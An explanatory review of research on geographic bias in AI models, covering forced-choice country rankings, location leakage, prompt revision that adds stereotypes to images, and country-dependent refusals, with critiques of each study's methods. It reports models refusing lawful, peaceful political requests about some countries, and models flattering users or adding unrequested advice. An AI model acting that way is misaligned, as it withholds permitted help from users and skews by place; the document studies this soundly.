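Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two places instead of rating them. Their 311 questions covered 197 countries, the states of Brazil and the United States, American and British cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. They told the model that it had to pick one place and answer with only its name.

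The researchers asked the model about every pair twice, with the names in both orders, because it sometimes favoured the first name. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose it neither time, and kept the same score if the answers differed. A country's score for one question could range from −196 to 196, and ranking the countries on that question took 38,612 queries.

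France ranked highest for bread and for artistic people, while many African countries ranked low on both. Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked high for intelligence, while the states of Amazonas and Maranhão ranked much lower. In the three cities with neighbourhood rankings, the model ranked areas with more white or affluent residents higher when asked where people were more beautiful. Some poorer countries did better on other traits. Iran came first for poetry, and Nigeria ranked high for music.

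Kerche and colleagues sort these results into five overlapping biases:

| Bias | Proposed mechanism | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | The model learns most from text that is easy to collect | Low ranks for bread in Africa, despite its many baking traditions |
| Pattern | Words that often occur together shape the answer | High ranks for intelligence in rich countries |
| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one common impression | Iran's first place for poetry |
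| Trope | Clichés that seem harmless pass through safety training | Costa Rica's first place for "vibes", probably from its slogan "pura vida" |
| Proxy | Something measurable replaces a vague quality | High ranks for happiness in US states with high incomes and long lives |

The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) presents these biases as part of the reason rich, well-documented regions do well, but in the paper they are interpretations of the maps. Kerche and colleagues had no access to the training text and did not measure how the rankings relate to other statistics. For example, they attribute Western Sahara's last place for musicians to averaging, but a lack of text would explain it just as well.

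Forcing a choice also exaggerates small preferences. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A model that gave Germany a probability of 60 per cent and Brazil 40 per cent would then choose Germany about 98 per cent of the time. In the invented case, model B could end up with the same ranking as model A, even though model B's marks were almost equal.

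OpenAI made a similar objection, according to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026). A ChatGPT spokesperson said that forced choices do not show how people typically use the product, and that older models do not show how current ones behave. Kerche and colleagues accept that their prompt suppresses nuance. About 16 per cent of the country comparisons still ended in ties or refusals, most often on insulting questions about stupidity or ugliness.

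They also give an example without a forced choice. Asked for the best country in the world, ChatGPT wrote a long answer with several criteria, but all the countries it listed were rich and most were Western. One answer proves little, but a larger test by Mor-Lan and colleagues points in the same direction. Their questions had no answer options or instructions, yet the models often gave American answers in other languages. That test shows an American default, but it did not test whether a model would say unprompted that Chadians are less intelligent.

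Some real uses do require a model to choose. A company might use one to pick between two job applicants or two cities for an office, and nobody there would see the careful answer that a chatbot user gets. The forced comparison is a reasonable test for such uses. For ordinary conversation, it is better evidence of which places a model favours than of how strongly it favours them.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* measured how readily models choose a region when the prompt indicates that both options are equivalent. Scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some models chose much more readily than others. The score does not depend on which region a model chooses, so a model that picked at random would also score high.

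### The same test on models from 2026

Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models with both ratings and forced choices in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*. Three models were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2). The study covered China's 34 provincial-level regions, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

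The models first rated their "default impression" of each region's residents on eight traits from 1 to 5. Four traits, including intelligence and ambition, made up a competence score, and the other four, including friendliness and trustworthiness, made up a warmth score. Across the 31 mainland regions, competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with regional GDP, and warmth had a correlation of −0.33. The models therefore tended to rate people from regions with larger economies as more capable but slightly less warm.

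By contrast, in the worldwide ratings that Manvi and colleagues collected, models rated residents of richer places as both more intelligent and more likeable. Psychologists find that people also hold mixed stereotypes like the Chinese ones. The wording of the request is a weakness, because a model asked for a default impression may report a stereotype that it would not apply to anyone.

The second test avoids this problem. In nine tasks from education, work and social life, the models chose between two candidates who were identical except for their home region. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region's candidate won every comparison and another's lost every one. In the work tasks, a region's GDP had an average correlation of 0.76 with its success.

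Di and colleagues used the standard deviation of regions' success rates to measure how much the regions differed. With 34 regions, the highest possible value is about 0.30, which a model reaches only if it ranks them in a strict order and always follows it. The models scored between 0.21 and 0.30, so most came close to a strict ranking.

How biased a model appears can depend heavily on whether it is asked for ratings or choices. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest differences between regions in its ratings, but its choices differed by the maximum of 0.30 in all three education tasks. GLM-5.2 had the largest differences in ratings and the smallest overall in choices. A company that checked only the ratings would probably pick the wrong model for selecting students.

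### Do the rankings reflect real differences?

Some comparisons between places are partly factual. Germany has a much lower homicide rate than Brazil, so a model that rates Germany as safer is not necessarily biased. Kerche and colleagues avoided questions with a published answer and warn against reading their rankings as correct or incorrect. But without a comparison to crime figures, their safety ranking cannot show whether the model rates Brazil as less safe than the facts justify.

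This defence does not work for beauty or morality, which have no accepted measure. It is also weak in the tests with identical candidates. One Chinese province may have better schools than another, but this is a poor reason to prefer its applicant when both applicants have the same record.

Poverty and continent are hard to separate in the worldwide ratings, but the models also tended to favour richer regions within Brazil and within China. A general preference for Europe over Africa therefore cannot fully explain the ratings. In Brazil, however, the poorer northern states also have larger Black, Indigenous and mixed populations, so the audit cannot separate the effects of wealth and race.

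### Other languages and newer models

Most of these studies used English prompts, and Kerche and colleagues list this among their limitations. Di and colleagues used Chinese in their main tests and then repeated the ratings in English. For every model, the regional rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.75 or higher. The worldwide rankings could still change in Swahili or Arabic, because a comparison of two languages with enormous amounts of online text is weak evidence about languages with less.

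Only some of the older findings have close counterparts in studies of models from 2026. Di and colleagues confirmed the link between wealth and perceived competence, and the effect of forced choices, but only within China. Chen and colleagues found selective recommendations in new models, but only for restaurants in American cities. The worldwide findings on themes in city descriptions, missing travel destinations and hardship in stories are based on models from 2022 to 2024. The 20.3 million comparisons used a small model that was already dated in early 2025.

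More accurate models can still be biased towards American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among the models that got more than 70 per cent right, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes (r = 0.64). A user in Mexico would still be better off with a more accurate model, because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

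### Is the bias structural?

Kerche and colleagues argue that geographic bias is built into language models because the models learn from an archive shaped by centuries of unequal publishing and because commercial incentives favour generic answers. They think better data and audits would reduce the harm, but that no technical fix can eliminate the bias.

Agreement between different companies' models is better evidence of a general bias than an audit of one model, which cannot show that all models are biased. In the Chinese study, the competence rankings of any two models correlated at 0.80 or higher, even when one developer was American and the other Chinese. This suggests that the models learned similar associations from overlapping text, although similar preference training could also contribute.

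Other results show that developers have some control. The bias scores of models from the same period differed sixfold, from 0.09 to 0.54. In the education tasks, GLM-5.2's choices correlated with regional GDP at only 0.17, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the other five models. GLM-5.2 still had strong preferences among the regions in these tasks, but they had little to do with wealth, and Di and colleagues do not explain why.

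## How location cues and prompt revision add stereotypes

Location cues and prompt revision both change the text that a model receives, usually without the user seeing it. Developers have good reasons for both, since a tax question has different answers in different countries and a three-word request leaves an image model a lot to fill in. But the added text can introduce a place, or a stereotype about a place, that the user did not ask for.

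### How a product passes on the user's location

A language model can take a user's location into account only if the location appears in the text it reads. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tests three ways for a product to add it. The first places a short profile, with a line that gives the country, above the user's message. The second uses the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which in this study began "You are a helpful assistant for a user in" and then named the country. The third, a hybrid method, does both.

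Location cues help when the correct answer varies by country. *MAPLE* (2026) trained small models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. These models were better at switching to the locally correct answer than models trained without the labels, and the web address alone accounted for most of the benefit.

Col and Chan studied requests for which the user's location is irrelevant, such as "Write a metaphor involving time." They call it location leakage when the answer refers to that location anyway. The leakage rate is the share of answers that name the country in the location cue.

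They combined 100 such requests with each of 193 countries, giving 19,300 answers per model and method. When the user was supposedly in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B compared time to "a tide in Kiribati". The table shows the leakage rates as percentages.

| Model | Profile | System prompt | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 21.6 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 | 12.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
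| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3 | 12.2 | 10.3 |

Without a location cue, no model's rate was above 0.04 per cent. Leakage also rose in a second test with story prompts, where Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.5 to 21.3 per cent with the hybrid method. All five models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

The paper's headline figure, a rise in leakage of up to 793 times, depends heavily on chance because Llama's baseline had only eight leaks. The raw counts, 6,121 and eight, give a ratio of 765, but 12 baseline leaks would have given 510. The share of Llama's answers that named a country for no good reason, nearly a third, is more informative. The paper's count of 1,714 leaks for Llama with the profile also looks wrong, because that is 22.3 per cent of about 7,700 answers, not of 19,300.

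### What the leakage rate misses

To find leaks, Col and Chan searched each answer for the country's name or any word in that name longer than three letters. They cut answers off at 500 characters, so they missed any later mention. The search also missed city names. Llama's answer for a user in Kyrgyzstan described a rug market in Bishkek, but it counts as a leak only if the country's name appears too.

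The search can also produce false positives. For a user in the Solomon Islands, it counts any answer containing the word "islands" as a leak. This may partly explain why Oceania had the highest leakage of any continent, relative to the average, in all five models. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only a few countries in Oceania have such names. The system prompt could also have raised the rates everywhere, because one version included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which might encourage local detail.

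Leakage is not always stereotyping, since the rate counts a mention of the tide in Kiribati the same way as a cliché about carpets, and some users may enjoy a local example. Col and Chan found no significant correlation between leakage and GDP per person.

They also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama then used that word in 0.5 to 2.9 per cent of its answers, up to 72 times the baseline. They conclude that a profile affects the output even when it contains no location. One answer did recommend "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals". But the baseline counts country names, while "unknown" is an ordinary word that appears in many stories. A fair comparison would count how often Llama writes "unknown" when there is no profile.

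Research on other personal details provides better evidence that profiles influence unrelated answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user profile placed just before the question made all 14 models more likely to agree with the user when they should not have, by an average of 7 percentage points. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer a factual question, such as what a balance sheet shows, and then add unrequested advice based on unrelated parts of the profile.

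### How an image service rewrites a request

In January 2025, researchers asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a picture of "an opposition politician in Australia". Before generating the image, the system expanded the request into a paragraph that put the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree nearby. In this step, called prompt revision, a language model usually rewrites the user's prompt. Most users cannot see the new text or turn the step off.

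The example comes from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier studies of bias in such systems examined only the finished images, which don't reveal whether a detail like the koala came from the rewritten prompt or from the image model.

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", covering 14 subjects from housing to policing. They added a country or territory to each prompt and translated it into a language used there, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced versions for 31 pairs of language and place, across 15 languages. Switzerland, for instance, appears in German, French and Italian. The full set has 8,960 prompts, including the 280 English ones that name no place.

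The researchers sent all the prompts to three commercial systems: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. The OpenAI systems refused some requests. For GPT-Image, the researchers chose the rewriting model themselves and used a small one, gpt-5.4-nano, to save money, so those results may not match what users of OpenAI's own products receive.

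### How far a country's name changes the text

The first measure, markedness, compares two revisions of the same prompt, one with a place and one without. A language model turns each revised text into an embedding, and the score is

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ is the embedding of the revision without a place, e₁ is the embedding of the revision with one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and rises as the texts diverge in meaning. The researchers averaged it over the prompts for each pair of language and place.

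The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland in Finnish had the highest, up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were nearly as high. So when a prompt names no place, the revised text is most like the text for an American scene.

Urman and colleagues point out that high markedness is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. DALL-E 3 also invented plenty of detail when the prompt named no place, turning "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, each from a different ethnic group.

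The comparison also mixes country with language, because the baseline prompts are in English and a Finnish prompt about Finland differs from them in both. Only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India have English versions, so the low score for the United States is most convincing when compared with the other three. GPT-Image also returned 53 per cent of its revisions in other languages, and the researchers had to translate these by machine before comparing them.

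### The flattening score

The second measure looks for cultural flattening, the same few words on every subject. For each revision, the researchers listed the words that the system had added, leaving out place names and common words such as "the". They then gave each added word a score that is high if the system often uses it for one place and rarely for others. "Fondue" scores high for Switzerland, while "table" scores low everywhere. Words in the top quarter of a system's scores count as distinctive. The flattening score combines two shares:

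prevalence = distinctive words ÷ all different words added for the place

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Scores were highest for Swiss and Nordic places. Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 with GPT-Image, and all three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. For Swiss and Nordic places, only 15 to 22 per cent of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts gained at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow" or "chalet".

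Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening. The formula does not enforce this, because in an arithmetic mean one high part can make up for a low one. They say they preferred it to the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in order to penalise unbalanced scores, but it is the geometric mean that does so. Two invented places show the difference:

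| Place | Prevalence | Spread | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.52 |

Place B fits the definition better, but place A gets the higher published score. The Swiss and Nordic results resemble place A's, so their position at the top may depend on the choice of mean. The researchers found the ranking fairly stable when they changed the cut-off for distinctive words or the number of top words, but these checks did not cover the choice of mean.

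Switching to the geometric mean would make the score match its definition, but the definition is questionable. Prevalence goes up when a system uses many different words specific to a place. If revisions for Egypt mentioned 400 local dishes, streets and garments, each in the right setting, prevalence would be high because the vocabulary was rich. Switzerland's low prevalence, by contrast, may reflect the narrowness that the score is supposed to detect. Prevalence also varies little because about a quarter of all word scores are above the cut-off.

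Spread is closer to the ordinary meaning of flattening, but it can reach 100 per cent even when no single word is common. This would happen if ten words each appeared in a separate set of 28 prompts out of the 280. It would be more useful to know how often a single word such as "snow" appears in prompts about, say, advertising or politics.

### Pyramids in Egypt, chalets in Switzerland

The researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they were stereotypical. Egypt's lists included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", Mexico's had "sombrero" and "mariachi", and Saudi Arabia's had "desert" and "palm". A request for "a person doing sports in Egypt" became a runner by the Nile with pyramids in the background.

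These lists show which words set a place apart, but not how often those words appear. Every place gets a top 20, even if its revisions are mostly ordinary. The method also favours clichés because it selects words that are rare elsewhere. Even the United States has "eagle" and "picket" (as in picket fence) on its DALL-E 3 list. The spread figures are a better guide to how often a place's typical words appear.

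Urman and colleagues suspect that the clichés come from shared training data and methods, because similar ones appeared in all three systems. But two of the three systems are from OpenAI, and hidden instructions telling the rewriting model to add local detail could have the same effect. This matters for the debate about pretraining filters, because a filter could contribute to clichés that come from training data but not to those that come from hidden instructions.

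The high scores for Switzerland and Finland show that flattening also affects rich countries, but its consequences can differ greatly between countries. For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) asked small groups from eight countries to judge Gemini's pictures of their own cultures. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture but considered none demeaning, explaining that Switzerland itself uses this idealised image to attract tourists. The Ugandan group called 60 per cent of its pictures demeaning. Even the pictures of Kampala, the capital, looked rural and poor, and one participant feared that such images would put tourists off.

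These percentages are rough because each group had only three or four people. The Nigerian group found just 3 per cent of its pictures demeaning. Members of the Swiss group also disagreed about accuracy. Its only German speaker objected to Bavarian lederhosen presented as Swiss, which the French speakers had not noticed. "Lederhosen" is also among the ten most distinctive words that Imagen added to Swiss prompts in French and Italian. Kiden and colleagues did not examine revised prompts, so it is unclear whether prompt revision put the lederhosen in their pictures.

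### Does the rewritten prompt change the picture?

In the commercial systems, places with more heavily marked text also tended to have more distinctive pictures. The rank correlation for individual prompts was about 0.3 for the two OpenAI systems and 0.5 for Imagen. The correlation does not show that the text caused the difference, because an image model may draw pyramids for Egypt even without such text.

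To test whether the revisions were the cause, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions of them to two open image models, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Everything else was the same, so any systematic difference between the pictures must come from the revised text. They used only the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, so that differences in language wouldn't affect the results. Another AI model described each picture, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions. The table shows some of the statistically significant changes.

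| Place | Image model | Word in the description | Original prompts (%) | Revised prompts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Flux | "union" (mostly the Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 |
| United Kingdom | SDXL | "decker" (as in double-decker) | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia | Flux | "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| United States | Flux | "suburban" | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| India | Flux | "kurta" (a long shirt) | 7.8 | 16.7 |
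| India | SDXL | "unpaved" | 6.7 | 0.0 |

This is good evidence that prompt revision can add stereotypes to pictures, although both image models also produced some typical Indian imagery from the original prompts. The last row shows that revision can also remove a cliché. With SDXL, revised prompts for India led to fewer unpaved roads but more marigolds and rickshaws, so one set of stereotypes partly replaced another.

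The study's summary scores are less convincing than the individual words. Markedness rose in both image models, but with Flux the median increase was largest for the United States, the supposed default. The researchers appear to have measured markedness as distance from pictures made from unrevised prompts that named no place, so any added detail could raise the score, including the sunsets that revision brought to SDXL's American and Australian pictures. The flattening score rose by 52 per cent for British pictures in Flux but by only 1 per cent for American ones. Some flattening scores are above 1, which is impossible for a mean of two shares. The appendix suggests that the researchers added the two shares without halving the sum.

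The researchers chose Flux because it has no built-in revision step, but according to *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025), it uses a language model to interpret prompts and can optionally expand them. Stereotypes in Flux's pictures from original prompts may therefore come partly from its language model. This does not invalidate the comparison between original and revised prompts, because Flux presumably processed both in the same way, and SDXL, which has an older kind of text encoder, gave similar results.

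Park and colleagues found that such a language model can influence pictures even when it doesn't write out a new prompt. They gave eight image models prompts such as "a botanist" and looked at gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, but not places. Models that use a language model to interpret the prompt showed less varied people. The built-in instructions seem to explain only a little of this, as removing them from one model, Qwen-Image, lowered its bias score from 0.902 to 0.890 on a scale from 0 to 1.

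Urman and colleagues added one test outside the English-speaking countries. They compared pictures from Swiss prompts in German, French or Italian with pictures from the same prompts in English and from GPT-Image's revisions of the English prompts. Revision again introduced typical words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while changing the language introduced unrelated ones such as "billboard". After revision, the median distance from the baseline was 0.78 for SDXL and 0.69 for Flux. These distances are harder to interpret because the paper does not give the medians for unrevised Swiss prompts in English, and unrevised prompts in the main test had already produced medians between 0.53 and 0.78.

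The causal evidence covers five countries and one rewriting model. For Egypt, the study shows that revision adds pyramids to the prompt, but it does not show how many pyramids the image models would have drawn from the original prompt.

### Africa and Latin America

Cameroon is the only sub-Saharan African country in the 31 pairs, and Mexico is the only Latin American one, so the rankings cannot show how prompt revision treats Honduras or Uganda. Cameroon appears only in French, although English is also an official language there. Urman and colleagues attribute such gaps to their budget and the difficulty of finding native speakers.

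Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, covered 206 nationalities but in much less depth. He had DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro each generate one picture per nationality for each of five activities, such as cooking, jogging and working on a laptop. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4 per cent of the 2,060 pictures overall, but in 70.4 per cent of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0 per cent of those for South Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa was also among the most affected regions.

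DALL-E 3's revised prompts partly explain the traditional clothing in its pictures. The word "traditional" appeared in half of the revised prompts that produced pictures with such clothing, compared with 17 per cent of the other revised prompts. One revised prompt for football specified players dressed for the sport but also "reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting clothes were impractical for playing.

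These figures somewhat overstate the link because they combine all five activities. "Traditional" appeared in 88 per cent of the revised cooking prompts but only 1 per cent of those for laptop work, and in cooking prompts it often described the food. Cooking was also one of the two activities with the most traditional clothing, so the activity alone would create some association between the word and the clothes. Comparing only cooking pictures would be a fairer test.

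Alsudais could not repeat the analysis for Gemini 3 Pro because Google's service did not return revised prompts for that model. Urman and colleagues could not include xAI's image service in their study because it stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026.

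## When systems refuse requests about some countries

While collecting revised prompts, Urman and colleagues also recorded when image services refused to produce a picture. Almost all of DALL-E 3's refusals were for prompts about politics. In that category, its refusal rate was 72 per cent for China, 66 per cent for Taiwan, 52 per cent for Ukraine and 50 per cent for Russia, but below 17 per cent for English prompts about English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 4 refused no prompts. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20 per cent of prompts in any category and showed no major skew between countries.

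The politics category had only 20 prompts per place, so any share of prompts would be a multiple of 5 per cent. The DALL-E 3 rates are therefore probably shares of the pictures requested, five per prompt. The researchers retried refused pictures up to five times, which often worked, and only 152 of all 8,960 prompts never produced a picture.

The prompts about China were also in Chinese, so the rates do not show whether the country or the language triggered the refusals. DALL-E 3 translated every prompt into English, but a filter may have screened the original first.

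### Country, language, location and developer

Whether a chatbot refuses to write a poem mocking the king of Thailand could depend on the country named in the request, the language of the request, the user's location or the developer's home country. A user can get around a refusal that depends on language by translating the request, but translation does not help if the refusal depends on the country named.

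Three large studies of text models handle these variables differently. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) varied all four, but not independently. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) swapped the country in otherwise identical requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) also changed the country, and kept the language and the user's location fixed.

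| Study | Country named | Language | User's location | Developer's home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Different statements for each of 12 countries | 13 languages | 12 countries, for hosted models | Mostly the United States and China |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Same requests with place names swapped | English, then Chinese for the Chinese models | Not varied | United States and China |
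| Oversight Board | Same requests about ten places | English | Australia | United States and China |
| Urman and colleagues | Same prompts about 31 pairs of place and language | Changes with the place | Not varied | United States |

### Hard and soft refusals

A hard refusal is either an explicit statement, such as "I cannot assist with this request", or an empty response. A soft refusal withholds help without openly declining. The model may answer a different question, leave out the sensitive part, bury the answer under warnings or change the subject.

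Hard refusals are fairly easy to detect. Lipphardt and colleagues had three language models judge each response and used the majority verdict. On average, the three judges marked between 7 and 10 per cent of responses as hard refusals.

Agreement was much lower on soft refusals. Gemini and ChatGPT marked about 16 and 17 per cent of responses as soft refusals, while a classifier the researchers trained for the purpose marked 54 per cent. Two people checked more than 12,000 of the verdicts and judged the classifier right in 91 per cent of cases.

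However, the people and the classifier used a very broad definition of refusal. When a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed and gave its reasons. The researchers count this as a soft refusal because the model did not go along with the user, though most people would call it a direct reply. The classifier may also have learned to recognise sensitive subjects instead of evasion, because its training examples of soft refusals were mostly answers to offensive or dangerous prompts, while its examples of normal answers were replies to remarks such as "Today's weather is sunny".

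Refusal detection can also fail in particular languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models refusing in Farsi often gave an explanation first and sometimes never refused explicitly. The automatic judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of the response. Studies can also count ignorance as refusal. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, some responses counted as refusals only because the model said it did not know the person.

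### Over 700,000 responses from 12 countries

Lipphardt and colleagues collected 1,118 statements and questions likely to provoke a refusal, on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and general dangers such as bomb-making. Most related to one of 12 countries, including China, Cuba, Germany and South Africa. The researchers translated them into the countries' languages and sent a selection to 15 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They accessed the hosted models through internet connections in all 12 countries and ran the downloadable ones on their own computers.

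The paper's strongest claim is that refusals depend on the user's location. Models gave a hard or soft refusal to 33.0 per cent of requests sent from Russia, compared with an average of 29.8 per cent. But only three of the eight hosted models were available in Russia, because OpenAI and Google blocked access. The Russian figure therefore excludes GPT-4.1, which had the lowest refusal rate of all 15 models (20.6 per cent), but includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest (38.4 per cent). The paper does not mention adjusting for this, so Russia's rate could be high even if no model treated Russian users differently. The blocking is a much clearer effect of location, since only DeepSeek answered requests from Cuba and Iran.

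Comparing a single model across locations avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused over 50 per cent of the statements about German politics when they came from India, about 35 per cent when they came from Germany and about 29 per cent when they came from Brazil. These gaps are large, but the paper singled out this example because it varied so much. The researchers also sent each query only once, and half the statements were chosen at random and seem to have differed between locations. When they simply told Qwen 2.5 where the user was, its refusal rate did not change significantly.

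The evidence on language is better, because it covers every model and location. German had the highest rate of hard refusals (13.3 per cent) and Zulu the highest rate of soft ones (24.9 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for German). If an audit counted only hard refusals, German speakers would appear to fare worst. Altogether, models refused 33.8 per cent of the time in Zulu, 27.6 per cent in German and 22.4 per cent in Portuguese.

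Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models respond cautiously in Zulu because they were trained on very little of it. A simpler explanation is that the models often misunderstand it. The definition of a soft refusal includes irrelevant answers, requests for clarification and misinformation, which a model with poor Zulu is likely to produce.

Chinese models refused more often when the statements concerned China. Among the downloaded models, the Chinese ones refused 36 per cent of these statements and the others 22 per cent. DeepSeek's hosted service refused 47 per cent and the other hosted models 20 per cent. On religion in China, hosted DeepSeek refused 41 per cent and its downloaded version about 24 per cent, so the hosted service may add restrictions. According to the paper's abstract, the downloaded version gave more soft refusals overall, but the figures in the results section show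 the opposite (23.2 per cent downloaded, 26.8 per cent hosted).

### Changing only the country

Statements about China and Germany differ in much more than the country, and a model may refuse some of them for good reasons. To control for this, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests that differed only in the city names and the name of the government. The requests came from an imaginary citizen and concerned lawful, peaceful activity in China, in a foreign democracy or in invented towns such as Kingsport.

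The 216 political requests covered 18 topics, such as pensions and election procedures. Half were for help with organising other people, for example for a petition or a strike, and the rest were for help with solitary research and writing. Half of all the requests supported the government and half opposed it. The table shows the percentage of English requests that ended in a hard refusal.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns |
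| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B) | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

One model, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels. The refusal rates for invented towns show that the models were reacting to China, not to place names in general.

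The Chinese models' refusals also depended on the kind of activity. They refused 60 per cent of the requests to organise people and 33 per cent of those for solitary work. They even refused 54 per cent of the requests for rallies and petitions in support of the government. This resembles what political scientists have found about Chinese internet censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses whatever might bring people together. The models were less selective, however, and refused 42 per cent of the solitary requests that criticised a government. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that always complied correctly identified 95 per cent of the solitary criticism, so an inability to tell criticism from organising does not explain these refusals.

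In Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries was about 20 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. This is partly because the models switched to soft refusals, which made up 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting these as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English.

The swap is good evidence that naming China changes how a given model responds, but much weaker evidence about Chinese regulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that developer origin is not randomly assigned, and that Chinese and American companies also differ in their training text, model designs and safety training. Eight models are very few for a comparison between two countries. In a separate test with harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra refusals were 18 percentage points more concentrated on politics, but 17 of the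 70 possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least as large.

All the foreign countries in the swap were democracies, so the experiment cannot show whether the systems were reacting to China or to repressive states in general. An older comparison, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), concluded that refusals did not differ across countries for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. It compared each country's own content, which is a weaker test than a swap.

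### Flyers and limericks about governments

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta financed. In March 2026 it tested ten models on requests about ten places, including several repressive states. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board made seven types of request about four leaders or institutions in each place and collected 13,524 responses.

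ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, led with the finding that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but not against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. The models together refused 34 per cent of requests for a critical flyer or limerick about the restrictive places, compared with 14 per cent for the permissive ones. These figures include some flyers and poems that contained no criticism, which the Board counted as refusals.

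The averages hide enormous differences between models. The table gives the percentages for eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |

Refusal rates also depended on the type of request. Models refused 41 per cent of requests for yes-or-no opinions about governments, for both groups of places, and nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence.

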